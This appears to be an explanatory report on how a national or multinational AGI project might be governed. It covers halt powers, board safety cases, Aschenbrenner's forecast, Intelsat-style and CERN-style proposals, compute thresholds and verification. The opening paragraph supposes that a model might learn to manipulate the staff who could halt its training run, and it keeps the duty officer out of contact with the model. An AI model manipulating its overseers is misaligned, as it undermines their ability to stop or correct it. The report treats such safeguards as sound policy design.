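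Any member of the technical staff who feared an imminent catastrophe could halt a run through a single duty officer. The officer would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Within about an hour, the person who stopped the run would have to justify the decision to the audit and risk teams. If the teams found the threat credible, they would refer it to the Board and a senior government official within several more hours. The Board would then decide whether to resume. The president could also order a halt, but only through the duty officer, because the data centre would have no outside connection.

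Toyota gives its production workers a similar power to stop the line. A saboteur on the project could misuse this power, so Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that staff could be allowed to request a pause but not order one, if the danger turned out to develop slowly enough. Short halts would be affordable. Spread over four years, the $585 billion of chips in Berg and Ho's plan would cost about $17 million an hour. A three-month pause would cost about $37 billion if the chips sat idle, but they could do other work in the meantime.

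The Board would also vote before and after pretraining, before anyone used the model inside the project, and before the model gained access to more systems or data. At each of these checkpoints, the developers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step was safe enough. The project could proceed only if a supermajority agreed. If the Board had five members and needed four votes, for example, two members could block the next step.

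Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's. If the Board applied the standard strictly, the project would probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time. A president who had promised to beat China would then have a strong reason to weaken the standard or replace the Board. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the Board its powers by law, and suggests copying the body that oversees safety at nuclear weapons facilities. That body has five members, who need Senate approval, and no more than three may belong to one party. This would make interference slower and more visible, though a determined president with a friendly Congress could still overcome these protections.

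### Has Aschenbrenner's forecast come true?

Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that a US government project would be under way between late 2026 and 2028. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he expected demonstrations of AI, and perhaps the discovery of Chinese spies in American laboratories, to alarm the government. The leading companies would then merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would approve trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He doubted that the government would nationalise the companies outright and thought a joint venture more likely, with the companies working for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

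His main reason was security. He thought no private company could keep its model weights from a Chinese intelligence service that made stealing them its top priority, and that protecting them would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring and limits on researchers' freedom to leave. He also thought company heads should not control the world's most powerful military technology, and that ordinary regulation would be too slow once AI began to improve itself.

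By December 2026 the US government was much more involved in AI than in 2024, but no large, centrally funded AGI project had begun. On 4 October President Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the Federal Trade Commission. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes its job as coordinating federal work and consulting companies and the public. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) notes that Trump did not specify its powers. A week before the force was created, AI executives had signed a voluntary accord under which they would largely police themselves.

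The Force is poor evidence about whether a project is coming. Aschenbrenner, who expected the government to start late and clumsily, might compare it to the uranium committee of 1939, which achieved little for two years before the Manhattan Project began. But we would also expect to see a weak committee if no project were coming.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic fits his forecast less well. A government that was preparing to merge the leading laboratories would have wanted Anthropic's staff and models, but the Pentagon tried to push the company out of its supply chain. The dispute does support his view that the government would resist letting a company head limit how the military uses AI. It also shows that a merger might be far from voluntary.

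Shared ownership has attracted more interest. In June 2026 Trump said that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). A minority stake would give the public some of the profits, but little say over training runs. The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants to go much further. His *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) argues that oligarchs should not control a weapon of mass destruction. Adam Thierer had already argued against government control in June, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on the grounds that every major technological revolution brings the same calls for it.

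Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, so his forecast may still come true. So far he looks right that the state would become involved, but private investors are funding the data centres that he expected Congress to fund.

### How likely is a government project?

The US government controlled about 28% of major innovations between 1886 and 2023, judging by an adapted version of researcher Bill Anderson-Samways's list. The list covers general-purpose technologies, ambitious scientific goals and technologies with both civilian and military uses. The government counts as controlling an innovation if it could make at least half of the important decisions about its development and first use. Joint projects count as fractions, which gives 7.7 government-controlled innovations out of 27.5.

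| Innovations on the list | Share under US government control |
|---|---|
| All | 28% |
| During the world wars and the Cold War | 35% |
| In peacetime | 19% |
| Costing the equivalent of at least $1 billion today | 38% |
| Costing less | 24% |

AGI would be expensive, and many officials see themselves in a contest with China, so the higher figures may seem more relevant. But only eight of the innovations were expensive, and three of those were under government control, so the true rate for expensive innovations could be anywhere from about 10% to 75%. The list also includes foreign inventions, such as the German automobile of 1886, so the share of American innovations under government control must have been higher than 28%. On the other hand, private companies already lead in AI, whereas they did not lead in nuclear weapons.

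In late October 2025, the median forecast on the Metaculus question *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* (Anthony, 2020) was 22 November 2027, from 89 forecasters. On a related question, forecasters gave only an 11.2% chance that a government project would include the developers of the first AGI. Both forecasts could be right if a government started a project and a company reached AGI first. The forecasts are more than a year old, and forecasters might well expect a later launch date now that the US government has chosen a task force and a voluntary accord.

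RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, argued in its 2026 "Freedom of Action" plan that the United States should not commit to one strategy yet (summarised in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 473*). RAND's researchers do not know how soon AI will become too dangerous, whether people can live safely alongside superintelligence, whether states can agree to hold back, whether one country can gain a decisive lead, or whether anyone can suppress rival programmes. A race would make sense under some answers and be disastrous under others, so they want the government to spend money now on safety research, monitoring computing power, ways to verify agreements, and emergency plans. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also published by RAND, likewise put avoiding disaster and preserving long-term choices ahead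 of winning a race.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks that the United States is mostly accelerating AI development and spending too little on precautions. He has a stake in the matter, but public budgets for precautions have been small so far, which supports his view. Keeping the option of a national project open would also require practical preparation, because power plants and security clearances take so long that a government that waited for certainty might be unable to start in time. A government could prepare secure sites, vet willing researchers and draft the Board's legal powers now, and most of that work would be useful even if private companies built AGI.

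## How could several governments share the project?

Governments that shared an AGI project would have to agree on who gives the orders, where the data centres go and who may use the models. They would also have to trust one another not to run a rival project in secret. Detailed plans differ on nearly all of these points, and on whether the United States should take part.

### A European laboratory with trusted partners

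*Building CERN for AI* (Centre for Future Generations, 2025) proposes to set up its laboratory as a Joint Undertaking, a body that the EU can create under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union to run research with governments and companies. The Good Lobby, a non-profit that compared six legal models for the Centre, preferred this one because a Joint Undertaking can accept private money, sell products, set its own salaries and admit countries outside the EU. It can also be created quickly. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, started work ten months after it was proposed. But EuroHPC had only 36 staff in 2023, and told the EU's auditors that it struggled to recruit specialists. The Centre would drop the hiring restrictions that EuroHPC imposed on itself.

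Each member state would send one political representative to a board, with votes weighted partly by investment. The European Commission might have a tie-breaking vote. Major decisions would need a weighted supermajority, and some, such as the rules for expansion, might also need a supermajority of the founders. The Centre leaves the exact thresholds to the negotiators, so nobody can yet tell which countries could block a given decision.

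The board would appoint an executive director and approve the release of important models but stay out of daily management. Two further boards of independent experts would advise it. One would audit whether the laboratory was keeping to its mission, and the other would assess plans to enlarge programmes or release models.

Britain, Switzerland and Canada would found the laboratory with EU countries. Full members would pay more, vote and see sensitive research, while partial members would see only less sensitive work. The members could expel a country that passed on technology without permission or deliberately obstructed the laboratory.

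The Centre for Future Generations would protect open research at the two lowest levels of the five-level security scale, and sensitive research at levels three and four. Level four should stop most standard operations by leading state hackers, but only level five is meant to stop their top-priority operations. A laboratory that reached the frontier would probably be a top priority for these hackers, and the Centre accepts that the laboratory might have to move up to level five.

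The laboratory would run three to ten research programmes at once. Some might combine neural networks with explicit logic, while others might build systems with mathematically proven limits or study what happens inside existing models. The Centre would consider the effort worthwhile even if only a tenth of the programmes met their goals. This is a sensible way to look for new ideas, but it conflicts with the aim of competing on scale. If ten programmes shared the planned 200,000 superchips equally, each would have a tenth of what the Centre thinks a competitive laboratory needs.

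### How Intelsat shared control of satellites

President Kennedy announced a global satellite communications system in the same 1961 speech in which he proposed the Moon landing. The United States could have built the system alone, but Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives reasons for sharing it. Officials wanted to win over developing countries, and feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a private system mainly for rich countries. They also needed other countries to agree on radio frequencies and ground stations.

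Congress passed the necessary law in August 1962. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed an interim agreement to create Intelsat. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system and hired other companies to develop the technology. The first satellite went up in 1965, and Intelsat had worldwide coverage by 1969.

Each country's votes depended on how much it expected to use the system. Later members could hold at most 17% of the votes, leaving at least 83% for the founders, and the United States was guaranteed at least 50.5%. Forethought puts the initial American share at 60.1%, but 61% fits its other figures better, because 83% of 61% is just above the guaranteed minimum.

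For fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States needed the support of members with another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. If members were still deadlocked after 60 days over matters such as budgets or launches, the United States needed only another 8.5%. In practice, members decided most things unanimously.

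The Americans got these favourable terms by promising to renegotiate them. The final agreement, in force from 1973, capped their share at 40% and gradually took management away from COMSAT. Intelsat had a near-monopoly for over a decade, then lost business to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables. Its members privatised it in 2001.

### An Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill adapted this arrangement to AGI in his January 2026 note for Forethought. His nine founding countries are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip industry.

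| Shareholder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Probably only if they join |
| Other countries, companies and individuals, who buy shares in stages | 23% | Countries only |

The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise manage. Member governments would ban other training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP unless the project approved them. They would also have to show that an approved model was not gaining the ability to automate much of AI research. The limit is twice the compute used to train Grok 4. If private runs have since grown by a factor of 2.4 to 4 a year, the largest already exceed the limit, so the rule would restrict American companies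 from the start.

With 52% of the votes, the United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as choosing the contractor, releasing weights or changing the treaty, would need two-thirds. The nine founders together would have 67%, a third of a percentage point more than they need. If the eight smaller founders had equal shares, each would hold just under 1.9%. If one of them refused, the other founders would have only 65.1% and would need votes from countries that had bought shares later.

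That calculation includes all the equity, even shares that nobody has bought yet or that carry no votes. MacAskill does not specify whether those shares should count. If only the founders' shares counted at the start, the United States would have 52 votes out of 67, or 78%, and could pass major decisions by itself. It would keep a two-thirds majority until other countries had bought more than 11% of the equity.

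MacAskill's summary of the plan also requires six of the nine founders to agree to any major decision, but his draft treaty leaves this safeguard out. Negotiators would have to put it back, because without it the allies might have no real say when the project began.

MacAskill also wants to stop the United States from seizing the project. The leaders of every founding country would have a kill switch for the data centres, and the project would encrypt the weights so that unlocking them would take six founders acting together. He suggests a method called Shamir's secret sharing. The key would be the height at which a random fifth-degree polynomial crosses the vertical axis, and each founder would get one other point on the curve. Any six points determine the curve, but five reveal nothing about the key.

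The encryption would protect stored weights well, but running the model requires decrypting them. Half of the chips would be in the United States, so the US government might be able to copy the weights while they are decrypted. MacAskill concedes that the US government might also refuse to accept foreign kill switches. In a milder version, each founder would own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

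Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* says in a footnote that its author has become more hesitant about the idea since he first wrote the note. He now thinks it more likely that AI will improve its own software less explosively, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to solve alignment. Either would reduce the value of giving one project a monopoly so that it has time to slow down. He still tentatively favours an international project, but does not plan to continue this research.

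### One laboratory for the whole world

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a stricter monopoly. A treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP everywhere except in one international laboratory. Its scientists would first try to build provably safe models that match existing ones, and would stop if they failed. They would work in separate compartments with no connection to the internet, and could go to prison for revealing secrets. *Taking control* (2023) adds the job of preventing anyone else from developing advanced AI illegally.

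The limit was already low in 2023, since training GPT-4 had taken about twenty times as much computation. It would also forbid Apertus, the open Swiss model, whose training took about six times the limit. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that a single laboratory might try too few ideas, and suggest that a network of fewer than ten laboratories could replace it, though this would be somewhat less secure.

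They do not address whether governments would agree to any of this. They cite the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, but manufacturers had substitutes for those chemicals. A closer precedent is the Atomic Development Authority, which the United States proposed in 1946 to control the world's dangerous nuclear facilities. It was never created. The Americans wanted controls in place before they gave up their bombs, and the Soviet Union wanted them to give up the bombs first.

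### A project without the United States or China

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that mid-sized economies could build frontier models together. A country that relies on American or Chinese AI can lose access to it, while one that avoids it may fall behind economically and militarily. The fear of losing access is reasonable, since American export controls led Anthropic to suspend two of its models for several weeks in 2026.

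These countries start far behind in computing power. In October 2025 the United States had AI computing power equivalent to 1,079,000 H100 chips, China had 231,000, and the other six members of the G7 had 79,000 between them. Abecassis and colleagues expect the leading computing cluster to cost about $21 billion in 2028. The EU hopes to raise more than that for its gigafactories but would spread the money over several privately led sites.

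They are more optimistic about recruiting people, because 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. These 87 might have a reason to move, but they include emigrants who have worked for American companies for years, so the figure doesn't predict how many would.

The partnership would share the cost of pretraining and preparing data, then concentrate on methods that need less computing power and on reliable AI for industry. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht is sceptical of such shortcuts. He thinks the evidence increasingly supports the fear of depending on the United States, but that a country seeking real independence must "compete on what we know to work". He is probably right if today's methods lead to AGI, in which case the partners would need many more chips. Otherwise, their choice of research could matter more than the size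 of their budget.

Middle powers also have less expensive options. Chatham House suggests that a country could make itself indispensable in one part of the AI supply chain. Taylor and Tan, in *AI Multilateralism*, propose jointly owned computing, data and models, starting with uses such as green energy trade and biosecurity monitoring. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* recommends a binding agreement to stop superintelligence from being built.

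| | European laboratory | Intelsat for AGI | MAGIC | Middle-power partnership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Outside | Majority owner | Member | Outside |
| China | Outside | Invited, but not as a founder | Member | Outside |
| Frontier training elsewhere | Continues | Needs approval above 10²⁷ FLOP | Banned above 10²⁴ FLOP | Continues |
| Sites | One research centre and one to five computing campuses | Half the chips in the US, half in other founding countries | One secure site in a neutral country | Members' data centres |

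### Why would the leading country join?

The European and middle-power plans avoid this problem by leaving the United States out, but the United States would remain free to race ahead of the participating countries. Under MAGIC, it would have to give up its lead entirely. An American government would probably agree only if it feared losing control of AI more than losing the race.

MacAskill's terms are much more attractive to Washington. Founders would invest in proportion to their equity, so if the project cost $244 billion a year, as in Berg and Ho's plan, the United States would pay about $127 billion and the other founders a combined $37 billion. Selling a further 23% of the equity could bring in $56 billion. The investors would still have to pay for the 10% set aside for countries in good standing.

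The allies could also secure the supply of chips, or threaten to withhold it. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that advanced chip factories currently have no substitute for. This gives the allies more bargaining power than they had when negotiating over satellites. Europe considered threatening to build a rival satellite system then, but realised it lacked the technology. Forethought warns that a more equal negotiation might also be slower.

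MacAskill thinks the harshest threats would become plausible only if governments expected superintelligence soon. He thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as comparable to electricity or the internet. In that case, the main appeal of a joint project would be sharing the cost, but American companies are already paying for frontier AI without giving any foreign government a vote.

### Contracts and sites

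Intelsat promised members contracts in proportion to their investment only if their companies matched competitors on price and quality. That rule would suit an AGI project better than ITER's system of in-kind contributions, but American companies would probably win most of the important work. MacAskill's proposal would partly compensate the allies with data centres holding half of the chips, which would also make those chips harder for the United States to seize.

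The Centre for Future Generations proposes a project with more members and at most five computing campuses. It rejects spreading the chips across every country because that would slow training. Instead, universities and companies throughout Europe would carry out the less sensitive programmes, and countries that hosted a campus might pay extra. Governments would not take part in decisions about individual programmes, because they might favour their own industries.

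Hausenloy and colleagues suggest putting the world laboratory in a country such as Singapore, because it has good relations with both the United States and China. A neutral host would avoid one argument over location, but a small country would have to protect an extremely valuable building from much stronger states.

### How quickly could members decide?

Intelsat took two years to go from an American law to an international agreement. If private training runs grew fourfold a year, they would become 16 times as large in that time. A Joint Undertaking might be faster, but only if governments had already agreed on funding and voting rules.

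MacAskill's project would probably make decisions fastest once it was running, because the United States would control daily business. It would also be easy to stop, because every founding country would have a kill switch. Perhaps it would be too easy, since one leader could use the switch to win an unrelated dispute. The European laboratory's director would have similar freedom in daily work, but a large coalition might take a long time to agree on a release.

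Hausenloy and colleagues do not propose a voting rule for their consortium, and choosing one would be difficult. According to *Lit review of some international organisations*, the IMF and the World Bank began with weighted voting, but developing countries campaigned against such systems in the 1960s and 1970s. The United States, however, would be unlikely to accept one vote per country.

Forethought recommends weighted votes with fixed shares. If votes followed population, a country might gain power after AGI by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. Fixed shares would prevent that, but could become very unfair as real populations changed. This is one reason to make the first agreement temporary. MacAskill would replace his proposed agreement five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever came first.

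### Could members train models in secret?

A lower limit on training is much harder to enforce. Suppose a chip has a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of it. A thousand such chips could reach MAGIC's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days. To reach MacAskill's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, a government would need a hundred thousand chips for more than nine months, and a site that large would be difficult to hide.

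Hausenloy and colleagues would require cloud companies to block large training runs, which should be fairly easy because those companies already track how much computing their customers use. This would not stop a government with its own data centre, so members would also keep a register of advanced chips and refuse to sell chips or chip-making equipment to countries that stayed outside or broke the rules. MacAskill requires countries in good standing to show that they have kept to the limit, but does not explain how inspectors would check.

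Both limits would also have to fall as developers learned to reach the same performance with less computing. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the amount needed falls about tenfold every two years. They expect monitoring between major rivals to be very difficult, though they think it might work for smaller-scale competition. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes an international organisation that would control the computing resources. That would leave less to inspect, but governments would first have to hand over their chips.

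The European and middle-power projects would not ban outside training, so they would have less to verify. Their members would mainly have to worry about someone taking the project's methods home for a national programme.

### Sharing the benefits without spreading the danger

Countries might accept limits on developing advanced AI themselves if they were given access to it. Ho and colleagues discuss a "Frontier AI Collaborative", a partnership of governments and companies that would develop or acquire advanced models and distribute them, especially to countries that could not build their own. Sharing models widely could spread dangerous ones, but if the partnership kept its models to itself, other countries would have less reason to obey the limits. Poorer countries might also lack the data centres and trained people to benefit from what they received.

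The Centre for Future Generations proposes that the project restrict access more tightly as its models improve. The project would publish the weights of safer models, license riskier ones to approved companies and run the most dangerous only on its own computers. Under MacAskill's proposal, the project would sell countries in good standing restricted access to its models over the internet. MAGIC would at first share scientific results, such as new medicines, instead of models.

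These arrangements would contain the technology better than open publication, but outsiders would depend on a supplier that could cut them off, and Abecassis and colleagues want to escape that dependence. Members might also leak the technology. One reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought that a multilateral project would find it hard, if not impossible, to stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone might be enough reason to reject one. To reduce this risk, Forethought proposes giving full technical access only to a few founders.

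### Should China be a member?

MAGIC would make little sense without China, which has the second-largest supply of AI chips and could take the lead if the moratorium left it out. But if China joined, it and the United States would have to trust one laboratory with a technology that each might want to use against the other.

MacAskill would invite China to invest but not to be a founder, since he expects the United States would not accept it as one. He also leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its chip factories, to make Chinese membership easier. Blocking a major decision takes more than a third of the votes, so even if China bought the whole 23% of shares on offer, it would need help from other members, such as the smaller founders, to block one.

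China might at first prefer to stay outside the project but in good standing. Its largest training run in 2025 used 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a sixty-seventh of MacAskill's limit, so it could collect its share of the profits by promising not to exceed a limit it could not yet easily reach. If its runs grew fourfold a year, they would reach the limit in about 2028. China would then have to choose between those benefits and its own frontier models, when the American-led project might be far ahead.
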